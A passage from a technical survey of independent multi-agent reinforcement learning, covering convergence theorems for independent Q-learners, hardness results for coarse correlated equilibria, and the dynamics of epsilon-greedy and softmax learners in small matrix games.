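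Most such proofs also treat the transitions that DQN draws from its memory as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on standard single-agent benchmark tasks and found that it fails systematically. In the sampled training batches, the correlation between transitions decays roughly exponentially with distance. Their paper, *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, also derives bounds on DQN's error that allow for this kind of dependence, but under these bounds the agent needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

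Their analysis still assumes one fixed MDP and models the memory as "strictly stationary" data from a fixed behaviour policy, meaning that the data's statistics never change. A single DQN already departs from these assumptions because its policy changes during training. Two DQNs in one game depart much further because the MDP changes as well. Garrido-Merchán points out that the network then learns an average over changing opponents that is not the value of any fixed game.

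The A/B game shows how that average can mislead. Suppose half of the stored rounds come from when the partner played A with probability 0.8 and half from after that probability fell to 0.3, and that the agent played A and B equally often in both halves. The average over the memory is then (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 for A and (1 + 3.5)/2 = 2.25 for B. B is now the better action, but the agent keeps preferring A until enough of the old rounds have left the memory.

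When two independent DQNs fail to learn a game, the cause could be the neural networks or the fact that both agents are learning at the same time. Researchers can separate these causes by removing one at a time. Freezing the opponent leaves a single-agent DQN problem, and replacing the networks with tables, where the game is small enough, leaves only the effect of simultaneous learning.

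## Games and algorithms with proved convergence, and proofs of hardness

Theorists have proved that independent learners converge in several classes of games, but usually after changing the learning algorithm. They have also proved, under common assumptions about computation, that no efficient algorithm can always succeed in games where the agents' interests only partly conflict.

### Stateless games

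In a stateless game, such as the A/B game (10 each if both play A, 5 each if both play B, nothing otherwise), the agents face the same choice every round. Even here, plain Q-learning has trouble because an agent updates only its value estimate for the action it just played, so its estimates are slow to reflect an improvement in an action it rarely plays.

Leslie and Collins proposed a remedy in 2005, individual Q-learning, which Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, set out in detail. The agent chooses its actions with probabilities that depend smoothly on its estimates:

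$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q_i(b)/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always plays the action with the highest estimate, but every action keeps some probability, and a tiny change in the estimates no longer flips the agent's behaviour. The agent also divides its learning rate by the probability of the action it has just played:

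$$Q_i(a) \leftarrow Q_i(a) + \frac{\alpha_t}{\pi_i(a)}\,\bigl[r - Q_i(a)\bigr]$$

At $\alpha_t$ = 0.01, an action with probability 0.05 gets a step of 0.2 in one round out of 20, and an action with probability 0.95 gets a step of about 0.0105 in the other 19. Both estimates move on average 1% of the way towards the action's current expected payoff per round. Dividing by the probability can also make the step too large. At $\alpha_t$ = 0.1, the rare action's step would be 2, and its estimate would overshoot the payoff. The convergence theorem assumes that the estimates stay bounded, and Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that capping the step at 1 ensures this.

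Leslie and Collins's theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games, in which both agents receive the same payoff. If both agents use the algorithm with suitably shrinking learning rates, their Q-values and current policies converge to a Nash distribution, a pair of policies in which each is the smoothed best response to the other. In matching pennies, both agents learn to play each action with probability one half, which greedy Q-learners cannot do.

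A Nash distribution can be a poor outcome. The A/B game has three Nash distributions at $\tau$ = 1. In the first, both agents almost always play A. In the second, both play B more than 99% of the time, and in the third, both play A about 27% of the time. The theorem does not determine which one a pair of agents reaches, so they can converge and still earn about half of what they could.

The proof connects Q-learning to fictitious play, an older model in which each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* explains that, because of this connection, Q-learners can oscillate forever in a three-action game that Shapley devised. Arslan and Yüksel also doubted, given the limits of fictitious play, that anyone would prove convergence for standard Q-learning even in all two-player coordination-type games, so they changed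 the timing of learning.

### Holding policies fixed while the values settle

Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm works in Markov games with any finite number of agents, states and actions. Each agent sees the full state and its own rewards, but not the other agents' actions, and it need not know that other agents exist. Play is divided into long exploration phases:

1. Each agent enters the phase with a deterministic baseline policy. It follows this policy throughout, except for a random action with a small probability ε.
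2. During the phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning. Its learning rates depend on the number of visits to a state and action within this phase, so they start high again every time.
3. At the end of the phase, each agent lists the deterministic policies whose action in every state has a Q-value within a small tolerance of the best.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it still keeps the policy with a fixed probability, called inertia, or else switches to a random policy from the list.
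5. The agents reset their Q-values to a bounded range and start the next phase together.

No baseline policy changes during a phase, so each agent faces one induced MDP and the proof for single-agent Q-learning applies. If the phase is long enough, then with high probability each agent's list contains exactly its best responses to the others' baseline policies.

Inertia stops the agents from swapping actions forever. Suppose one agent's baseline in the A/B game is A and the other's is B. Both earn almost nothing, so each one's best response is to switch. If both always switched, they would swap actions after every phase and never agree. With an inertia of 0.5, after each phase there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, and they then agree. The chance that they still disagree after ten phases is below 0.1%. They are equally likely to agree on A or on B, so this algorithm doesn't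 favour the better equilibrium either.

The theorem applies to weakly acyclic games. A policy is a strict best reply if it is a best response to the other agents' current policies and improves on the agent's own current policy from at least one starting state. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best replies, made by one agent at a time, leads to a deterministic Nash equilibrium. That sequence may be hard to find, and other sequences may cycle. Every fully cooperative game with a common discount factor is weakly acyclic, as is every Markov potential game, in which a single function improves whenever any agent improves its own return by changing policy alone. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

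If the agents always know their exact best responses, then from any joint policy they have at least some fixed chance of reaching an equilibrium within a fixed number of revisions, and none of them has a reason to leave it. They therefore reach an equilibrium with probability 1. Arslan and Yüksel proved that agents with learned Q-values follow this process closely enough, provided that ε and the tolerance are small and some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other. If the phases have a fixed length that is long enough, the baseline policies form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired at every late phase. If the phases instead lengthen fast enough, the baseline policies settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

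How long the phases must be depends on the game. Arslan and Yüksel tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other agent loses 1. The state is a signal that correctly records, with probability 0.7, whether both cooperated in the previous round. The game has two equilibria for patient agents: both always defect, or both cooperate whenever the signal shows cooperation. The simulation ran 1,000 policy revisions from each of the 16 possible starting points:

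| Steps per phase | Share of the time at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The game has only two states and two actions per agent, so phases of 100 steps are already long relative to its size. The percentages also combine the cooperative and uncooperative equilibria. Arslan and Yüksel give a second algorithm that tests one random alternative policy per phase against the baseline. It converges in a larger class of games but requires keeping two sets of Q-values.

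### Phases of different lengths

Agents that revise their policies together must agree on a timetable. If one agent revises in the middle of another's phase, the second agent's Q-values mix data from two environments. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the need for a common timetable. Each agent chooses its own phase lengths, provided they all lie between some minimum $T$ and a fixed multiple of $T$.

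The main change is a constant learning rate. Shrinking rates are harmless in a synchronised phase, but they make an agent slow to adjust when the environment changes partway through. Inertia also helps here by making it likely that, for stretches, no agent changes policy and the estimates can catch up.

In weakly acyclic games, the baseline policies then form an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired at each sufficiently late time, provided the learning rates are small enough for that probability and $T$ is long enough for those rates and the spread of phase lengths. This is weaker than settling permanently on one equilibrium, because constant learning rates leave noise in the estimates that can occasionally mislead an agent into leaving.

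Yongacoglu and colleagues report that, outside weakly acyclic games, related synchronised algorithms lead play into a set of joint policies that players never leave by best responding, although play may keep cycling within it. They also describe a version for cooperative games that stores past performance and searches randomly for the best joint policy, which addresses the problem of settling on B.

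Plain independent DQN has nothing like these phases, since its target network does not hold the other agents' behaviour fixed. (Some experiments with deep networks have the agents take turns at learning quickly and slowly.)

### Zero-sum Markov games: slow values and fast policies

Two-player zero-sum games often have no deterministic equilibrium, so they need a different method. Shapley introduced one in 1953 for games whose rules are known. It starts with a guess $v(s)$ of what the first player can guarantee from each state $s$. In each state, the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state defines a stateless zero-sum game, and solving that game gives a new $v(s)$. Repeating this update converges because it is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, like the Bellman operator.

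An independent learner cannot solve the stateless game directly, since it never sees the opponent's actions. It can play that game with individual Q-learning, however, if the guesses for the next states hardly move in the meantime. Sayin and colleagues built their 2021 algorithm on this idea, which Ozdaglar and colleagues describe as a two-timescale method. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values for its own actions and a separate table of state values $v_i(s)$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, it updates both:

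$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}\bigl[r_i + \gamma\, v_i(s') - Q_i(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$v_i(s) \leftarrow v_i(s) + \beta\,\Bigl[\sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q_i(s,b) - v_i(s)\Bigr]$$

Both rates shrink with the number of visits to $s$, but $\beta$ shrinks faster, so $\beta/\alpha$ goes to zero. With $\alpha = 1/n^{0.6}$ and $\beta = 1/n$ after $n$ visits, the ratio is about 0.06 after 1,000 visits and 0.004 after a million. The policies therefore have more and more time to adapt to each small change in the values. In ordinary Q-learning, by contrast, the bootstrapped part of the target moves as quickly as the Q-values.

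The two agents keep separate values, which need not sum to zero. The stateless games they play during learning may therefore not be zero-sum, even though the original game is, and in general-sum games smoothed or fictitious play can cycle. Ozdaglar and colleagues show how to handle this difficulty in a related algorithm whose agents do see each other's actions. Let $D$ be the largest absolute sum of the two players' Q-values in any state. In their proof, the fast learning eventually brings the sum of the two state values below about $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ is any fixed number between 1 and $1/\gamma$. The slow updates pull the sum of the Q-values towards $\gamma$ times the sum of the state values, so each round multiplies the bound on $D$ by $\lambda\gamma$, which is less than 1. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $\lambda$ = 1.05, the factor is 0.945. $D$ therefore shrinks to zero, and the value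 updates come to follow Shapley's method.

For agents that see only the state and their own rewards, the theorem bounds the long-run distance between each agent's state values and the equilibrium values by

$$\tau\,\log\bigl(|A_1||A_2|\bigr)\,g(\gamma)$$

where $|A_1|$ and $|A_2|$ are the numbers of actions and $g(\gamma)$ grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma$ = 0.9, $g$ is more than 210. With two actions each and a temperature of 0.01, the bound is then about 2.9, which is loose when rewards between −1 and 1 produce values between −10 and 10. The agents may well do much better than the bound, and a temperature that falls to zero at the right speed can remove the error completely, under a stronger condition on how the states connect. The corresponding result for behaviour concerns a weighted average of each agent's past policies, which ends up close to a Nash equilibrium.

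The theorem assumes that the agents visit every state infinitely often and that the estimates stay bounded. Neither agent needs to know that the game is zero-sum. DQN's target network also slows the bootstrapped part of the target, but each refresh copies the whole network at once, and the gap between the speeds of the target and online networks does not keep widening. DQN uses the highest estimate in the next state, which encourages deterministic play.

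Other researchers have proved different guarantees for this class. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) cites Wei and colleagues (2021) on the convergence of the current policies, rather than their average, and Cai and colleagues (2023) on agents who learn only from the payoffs of the actions they play. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a policy-gradient method in which one agent learns much more slowly than the other, and the guarantee covers only one of them.

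### A weaker equilibrium for general-sum games

Shapley's method has no counterpart in general-sum games, where the agents' rewards need not be equal or opposite, because the stateless game in each state no longer has a unique value. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also computationally hard, even without states. The problem is complete for a class called PPAD. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. In the standard PPAD problem, the solver knows the start of one path in an enormous network of one-way paths and must find the end of a path, or another start, using only a rule that gives the neighbours of any point. A solution always exists, but the paths may be exponentially long, and theorists doubt that any algorithm can always find a solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than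 a fixed power of the problem's size.

Theorists therefore often aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over joint policies, and let $V_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward when all agents follow $\pi$. The distribution is a CCE with error $\xi$ if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\bigl[V_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\bigl[V_i(\pi)\bigr] + \xi$$

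This means that no agent gains more than $\xi$ by committing to a policy of its own before the draw from $\mu$. In the A/B game, a public coin toss that sends both agents to A or both to B is a CCE. Each agent earns 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for always playing A and 2.5 for always playing B. No pair of independent policies can reproduce this distribution, because the agents' choices depend on the same coin.

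In stateless games, independent learning leads to a CCE almost by definition. An agent's regret is what it would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight, minus what it did earn. Let $\mu$ give equal weight to the joint policy of each round played. The most an agent can gain by deviating from $\mu$ is its regret divided by the number of rounds. So if every agent uses one of the many algorithms whose average regret goes to zero, $\mu$ approaches a CCE.

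The second half of this argument fails in Markov games, where keeping regret low is much harder. An agent that changes its policy in an early state also changes which later states it reaches, and Yorulmaz and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle. The agent has to weight its mistakes in each later state by how often the alternative policy would have reached that state, which depends on the other agents' changing policies, and the agent cannot see those policies.

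### What no efficient algorithm can do

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2023 that computing a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in a discounted general-sum game is PPAD-hard, a result that Yorulmaz and colleagues summarise. In such a CCE, the distribution over joint actions depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier play. This is the form of solution that a set of fixed Q-tables would most naturally represent. The result applies even to a central computer that knows all the rules, so the obstacle is more than a shortage of good algorithms. The same paper gives a polynomial-time method for learning a CCE that may vary over time, but the agents need a shared source of random numbers.

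Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved that it is PPAD-hard for independent learners to all achieve low regret in every general-sum game with a fixed number of steps, $H$. If the learners all have low regret over $T$ episodes, the $T$ joint policies they played form a CCE. Each of these joint policies is a product, meaning that the agents randomise independently of one another. The proof shows that finding any such list of policies is hard, even for a central planner.

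The hardness proof converts a stateless two-player game into a Markov game with many steps, so that a short list forming an approximate CCE of the Markov game can be used to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original one. Because the Markov game has many steps, an agent that remembers the play so far can work out roughly how its opponent on the list will act, within a number of steps proportional to $\log T$, and exploit this for the rest of the game. If no such deviation increases an agent's payoff, the two agents must at some point already be playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Checking the candidate pairs from the list one by one is enough to find it.

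Yorulmaz and colleagues extended this to discounted games of unlimited length. They rely on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, under which the path problem takes exponential time. Their theorem holds for any fixed rational discount factor $\gamma$ and any polynomial limit on the length of the list. No polynomial-time algorithm can then always find a CCE whose error is below a certain inverse power of the game's size, such as $1/N^2$ for a game whose description has length $N$. (The required power depends on $\gamma$ and on the limit.)

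The theorem requires such high accuracy because of discounting. The proof embeds an $H$-step game in a discounted one that goes to a dead-end state after step $H$. Rewards at the last step count for $\gamma^{H-1}$ as much as those at the first, so an error of $\xi$ in the discounted game can correspond to an error of $\xi/\gamma^{H-1}$ in the original. For $H = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error grows about 7.4-fold. The construction needs $H$ to grow with the logarithm of the game's size, so $1/\gamma^{H-1}$ grows as a power of that size, and the allowed error in the discounted game must shrink at least as fast.

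These theorems concern the worst case. If their assumptions hold, no fast method works in every general-sum game, so tuning independent DQN cannot produce one. A pair of learners may still do well in a particular game, and the theorems do not cover two-player zero-sum games or games with a common reward, for which the algorithms above have guarantees.

### A slow algorithm that works in every general-sum game

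The same 2026 paper also contains a positive result. In its algorithm, layered optimistic mirror descent, each agent keeps a separate table of action probabilities for every step of the game. After each episode it shifts probability towards the actions with better Q-values, using the latest Q-values as a forecast for the next episode. The learning rate depends on the position in the game. With $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, the rate at step $h$ is proportional to

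$$T^{-\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}}$$

For three steps and 10,000 episodes, this makes the rates proportional to 0.0016, 0.025 and 0.40. The policies at early steps determine how often play reaches each later state. Because these policies change slowly, so do the frequencies that caused the difficulty with regret, and the policies at later steps have time to adapt.

The average of past play then approaches a CCE, with an error proportional to $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving the error takes about ten times as many episodes in a game with three steps, and about 1,300 times as many in a game with ten. For a discounted game, the agents run the algorithm on only the first part of the game and play at random afterwards, when rewards hardly count. The length of this first part grows with the logarithm of $1/\xi$, so the running time is "quasi-polynomial", meaning a power of $1/\xi$ whose exponent grows slowly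 as $\xi$ shrinks.

For two agents with two actions each, costs between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the formula gives 51 steps and more than $10^{400}$ episodes as sufficient to guarantee an error of 0.1, which is 1% of the possible range. Presumably far fewer episodes are needed, since the CCE error fell steadily over 1,000 episodes in simulations of four small games.

The basic version also assumes that after each episode every agent learns its exact Q-values against the others' current policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues remove this assumption by having the agents hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes and estimate the Q-values from their own rewards, much as Arslan and Yüksel's agents do. This version requires that every action have a minimum probability and that exploring agents reach every state often enough. The problem's exact complexity, between the lower bound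 and the quasi-polynomial algorithm, is still unknown, as is whether a polynomial-time method exists if agents only have to do as well as the best memoryless policy.

All of the positive results assume that agents see the full state and store their values or policies in tables. The table below lists other differences from plain independent DQN.

| Game class | Algorithm | What converges | Further differences from plain independent DQN |
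|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, two players, zero-sum or partnership | Individual Q-learning (Leslie and Collins) | Q-values and current policies, to a Nash distribution | Smooth action probabilities; learning rate divided by the action's probability; no replay memory |
| Weakly acyclic Markov games | Decentralised Q-learning (Arslan and Yüksel) | Baseline policies, to a deterministic Nash equilibrium | Policies fixed during long common phases; inertia; no replay memory |
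| Weakly acyclic Markov games | Asynchronous version (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | Baseline policies are at an equilibrium with high probability at any late time | Policies fixed during each agent's own long phases; inertia; no replay memory |
| Two-player zero-sum Markov games | Two-timescale Q-learning (Sayin and colleagues) | State values and averaged policies, to near a Nash equilibrium | Separate, slower state values; smooth action probabilities; corrected learning rates; no replay memory |
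| General-sum Markov games | Layered optimistic mirror descent (Yorulmaz and colleagues) | Average of past play, to a CCE, possibly very slowly | Direct updates to action probabilities; slower learning at earlier steps; exact Q-values or blocks of fixed policies |

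## How independent Q-learners behave in small matrix games

Researchers often study independent Q-learning in matrix games, which are stateless games with only a few actions per agent, where a small table lists every payoff. Two agents with two actions each have four Q-values between them, so researchers can write equations for how these values change or simulate thousands of runs. Because there is no neural network and the discount factor is 0, any problems likely come from the agents learning at the same time.

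Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, replaced the random payoffs with their averages. In their model, agent $i$'s estimate for action $a$ changes in each round by

$$\Delta Q_i(a) = \pi_i(a)\,\alpha\,\bigl[\bar r_i(a) - Q_i(a)\bigr]$$

where $\bar r_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against the other agent's current policy. The factor $\pi_i(a)$ appears because an agent updates only the action it plays. At ε = 0.1, the estimate for the greedy action therefore moves at 19 times the speed of the other one, for the same gap between estimate and payoff. Much of the strange behaviour below comes from this difference.

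The expected payoffs jump whenever the other agent's greedy action changes. Gomes and Kowalczyk tested the model on a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always pays an agent more than cooperating, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One agent's estimates were approaching 4.2 for defecting and 2.4 for cooperating until shortly after round 20, when the other agent switched from cooperating to defecting. They then moved toward 1.8 and 0.6. The median of 5,000 simulated runs followed these curves closely, with a rounder bend because the switch came at a slightly different time in each run.

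### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the matcher wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. At the only Nash equilibrium, both agents play each action half the time. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 cannot do this, because it plays its greedy action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Against such an opponent, one action wins an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per round and the other loses the same amount.

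| Matcher's greedy action | Mismatcher's greedy action | Worth to matcher | Worth to mismatcher | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.9 | −0.9 | Mismatcher |
| Heads | Tails | −0.9 | 0.9 | Matcher |
| Tails | Tails | 0.9 | −0.9 | Mismatcher |
| Tails | Heads | −0.9 | 0.9 | Matcher |

In every row, one agent could turn a loss of 0.9 into a gain of 0.9 by switching. Each switch leads to the next row, and the last row leads back to the top.

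The losing agent is slow to switch. Suppose the matcher has preferred tails for so long that the mismatcher values heads at 0.9 and tails at −0.9, and the matcher then changes to heads. With a learning rate of 0.1, the equation above gives 23 rounds before the mismatcher's preference changes. By then both of its estimates are about −0.7. The mismatcher switches because its estimate for heads has fallen to the level of its outdated estimate for tails, not because it has learned that tails is now worth 0.9.

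Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, sketch a proof that the share of rounds in which each agent plays heads approaches one half as the learning rate goes to zero. Only this average converges, because the greedy actions never stop switching. An opponent who knew an agent's current greedy action could win 0.9 per round from it.

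### Shared payoffs and the climbing game

Agents with the same payoffs still have to coordinate on a joint action. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compared independent learners with "joint-action learners", which see their partner's actions and learn a value for every joint action. Both kinds of learner explored less over time. In a game that pays 10 if the agents choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, the independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of 100 trials.

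The joint-action learners did only slightly better. They average their joint values over the partner's expected actions, which gives a value close to the one an independent learner estimates directly.

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is harder. The table shows the payoff both agents receive for each pair of actions, and each action's average payoff against a partner who plays at random.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Row agent's average |
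|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Column agent's average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is top and left, which gives a reward of 11. Early in training both agents explore heavily, so each learns values close to each action's average reward against a nearly random partner. The column agent comes to prefer right and the row agent bottom, and they receive 5. The row agent then moves to middle, which gives 6 against right, and the column agent moves to centre, which gives 7 against middle.

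Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stayed at the payoff of 7, because any agent that deviates alone earns 6 or less. If the row agent played only top and middle, it would need to play top in more than 47% of rounds for the column agent to prefer left to centre. With occasional exploration, the row agent plays top far less often than that.

Claus and Boutilier also tested a game in which each agent has one safe action and two risky ones. The payoff is 2 if both choose the safe action, 10 if they choose matching risky actions, a penalty $k$ if their risky actions don't match, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, a risky action has an expected payoff of $(10+k)/3$ and the safe one 2/3, so the safe action looks better when $k$ is below −8. Their plot, based on 100 trials per setting, shows joint-action learners reaching the payoff of 10 less often as the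 penalty grew, and they report the same pattern for independent learners.

They also state a theorem for repeated cooperative games. If the learning rates shrink properly and exploration fades to zero while every action is still tried infinitely often, then with both kinds of learner the probability of playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1. That equilibrium need not be the best one, and the paper supports the theorem with an informal argument. Claus and Boutilier warn that the guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games, because fading exploration makes each move towards an equilibrium slower than the last.

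Joint-action learners can escape poor equilibria by exploring optimistically, giving extra weight to the best payoff an action could bring. With $k$ = −10, learners that combined this optimism with realistic beliefs about their partner reached a payoff of 10 every time. Independent learners do not estimate values for joint actions, so they cannot explore this way, although researchers later tried letting them discount low payoffs.

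### Every game with two agents and two actions

Wunder and colleagues worked out how two ε-greedy Q-learners with very small learning rates behave in every game with two agents and two actions each. They sorted the games by their Nash equilibria and by whether some other outcome pays both agents more than equilibrium does. (Where a game has several equilibria, they compare with the lowest-paying one.)

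| Nash equilibria | No outcome pays both agents more | Some outcome pays both agents more |
|---|---|---|
| One, with random play | Matching pennies: the mix of actions approaches equilibrium | "Spoiled child": play never settles |
| Two deterministic, one with random play | Bach or Stravinsky: play settles on a deterministic equilibrium | Chicken: play settles or cycles, depending on the initial estimates |
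| One, with a dominant action for at least one agent | Deadlock: play settles on the equilibrium | Prisoner's dilemma: play settles or cycles irregularly, depending on the initial estimates |

The prisoner's dilemma is the most surprising case, because defecting is better whatever the other agent does. In Wunder and colleagues' version, both agents earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other agent earns 0. Suppose ε = 0.1 and both agents currently estimate that cooperating is better. Cooperating then earns 2.85 on average and defecting earns 3.85, but each agent defects in only about one round in 20, so its estimate for defecting rises slowly.

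Once that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. Its partner's payoffs collapse, and soon the partner defects as well. Defecting is now worth only 1.15, and the agents learn this quickly because they defect in 19 rounds out of 20. Cooperating is worth even less, 0.15, but they rarely try it, so their estimates for it stay high. Before long defecting looks worse than cooperating, and both agents go back to cooperating. (Wunder and colleagues also describe intermediate phases in which one agent exploits the other.)

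The cycle stops only if the estimates sink far enough. The paper's threshold formula gives about 1.2 for these payoffs when both agents defect and an agent's two estimates are equal. Above that level, the estimate for defecting falls faster and the agent returns to cooperating. Below it, the estimate for cooperating falls faster, and the agents defect from then on.

In the run that Wunder and colleagues report, the agents cycled and earned about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, while a method that adjusts action probabilities directly converged to the equilibrium and earned 1. When the Q-learners cycled in chicken, they averaged at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the mixed-strategy equilibrium. The agents earn more in these games because they fail to converge. Lowering the exploration rate ε also increases cooperation, since the length of the cooperative spells is proportional to 1/ε.

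### Softmax exploration and the replicator equation

As in Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning, a softmax (or Boltzmann) agent at temperature $\tau$ plays each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\tau)$. The smooth policy makes the mathematics easier. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, start from learners whose estimates all move towards their current expected payoffs at the same rate:

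$$\dot Q(a) = \alpha\,\bigl[\bar r(a) - Q(a)\bigr]$$

For any two actions, the softmax rule gives $Q(a) - Q(b) = \tau \ln\bigl(\pi(a)/\pi(b)\bigr)$. Differentiating the softmax rule and using this relation to eliminate the Q-values leaves an equation for the policy alone, with time measured in units of $\tau/\alpha$:

$$\frac{\dot\pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \bar r(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\bar r(b) \;-\; \tau\sum_b \pi(b)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

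Without the last term, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Here the actions are the types and their payoffs are their fitness. The last term comes from exploration and pulls the policy towards playing all actions equally often.

In matching pennies, under the replicator equation alone, the two policies circle the 50/50 point in closed loops. Exploration turns the loops into an inward spiral. Close to the 50/50 point, each loop multiplies the policies' distance from it by $e^{-2\pi\tau}$, which is about 0.53 at temperature $\tau$ = 0.1. Kianercy and Galstyan show that in every game with two agents and two actions, any positive temperature rules out permanent cycles, so the policies always converge.

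The learners converge to a quantal response equilibrium, which Leslie and Collins call a Nash distribution, where every agent plays the softmax response to the others' policies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, so each agent cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$, which is 27% at $\tau$ = 1 and about 2% at $\tau$ = 0.25. The agents do not cycle, and as $\tau$ falls to zero they approach mutual defection and a payoff of 1.

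Exploration keeps the agents away from the Nash equilibrium, and Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give an exact formula for the distance. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most that any agent can gain by changing its policy alone is

$$\max_i\;\tau_i\Bigl[\max_a \ln\pi_i(a) - \sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\pi_i(a)\Bigr]$$

For the prisoner's dilemma at $\tau$ = 1, this is 0.27. In matching pennies it is zero at every temperature, because equal probabilities are already the Nash equilibrium. High exploration is therefore harmful only in some games.

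Temperature can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the A/B game, both agents earn 10 if both play A, 5 if both play B and nothing otherwise. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations for this game have a stable point near each deterministic equilibrium when $\tau$ is below about 1.6, but only the one near A when $\tau$ is higher. Two agents stuck on B could therefore double their payoff by raising their temperature past 1.6 and then lowering it again.

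Temporarily increasing exploration can also lower payoffs. Suppose B pays an agent 7 whatever the partner does, while A still pays 10 if both play it and 0 otherwise. Above a temperature of about 0.9, the only remaining rest point is the one near B, so two agents who had been earning 10 would earn 7 after a burst of exploration. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove that, for any factor $M$, exploring for a while multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least $M$ in some games and divides it by at least $M$ in others.

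They also extend the convergence result to weighted potential games with any number of agents. In these games, an agent's gain from changing its own action equals the change in a single shared function, multiplied by a constant specific to that agent.

### Many agents and changing states

With more agents in a game, each has more moving targets. A 2018 study by Sanders and colleagues found that learning with low exploration usually fails to converge as the number of agents grows, with failures from as few as five agents. Every agent in that study affected every other. Hussain and colleagues instead placed the agents on a network, where each plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. They proved that softmax learners converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature exceeds

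$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,d$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has and $\sigma$ measures how far the payoffs of neighbours are from cancelling out. The total number of agents does not appear. If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, $\sigma$ is zero and any positive temperature is enough.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended this to random networks, where each pair of agents is connected with probability $p$. The temperature required for convergence depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours, $p(N-1)$ for $N$ agents. In their simulations of one game, 150 agents with $p$ = 0.05, or about seven neighbours each, converged at temperatures below 2. With $p$ = 0.75, as few as 25 agents, with about 18 neighbours each, could fail to converge.

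These simulations are a better test of stability than of performance. In two of the three games, playing every action equally often is already a Nash equilibrium, so heavy exploration does not lower the agents' payoffs. The learners also update every action's estimate in every round, using the payoff that the action would have earned, which an ordinary independent learner cannot observe.

When actions also change the state, chaos can appear even with two agents. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a version of matching pennies with two states. The agents swap the roles of matcher and mismatcher between the states, and the state changes whenever the first agent plays heads. Without exploration, the policies followed closed loops at a discount factor of 0 and became chaotic at 0.95, where tiny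 differences in the starting policies led to very different paths. With a modest reward for randomness, ten runs from different starting policies all converged to 50/50 play in both states.

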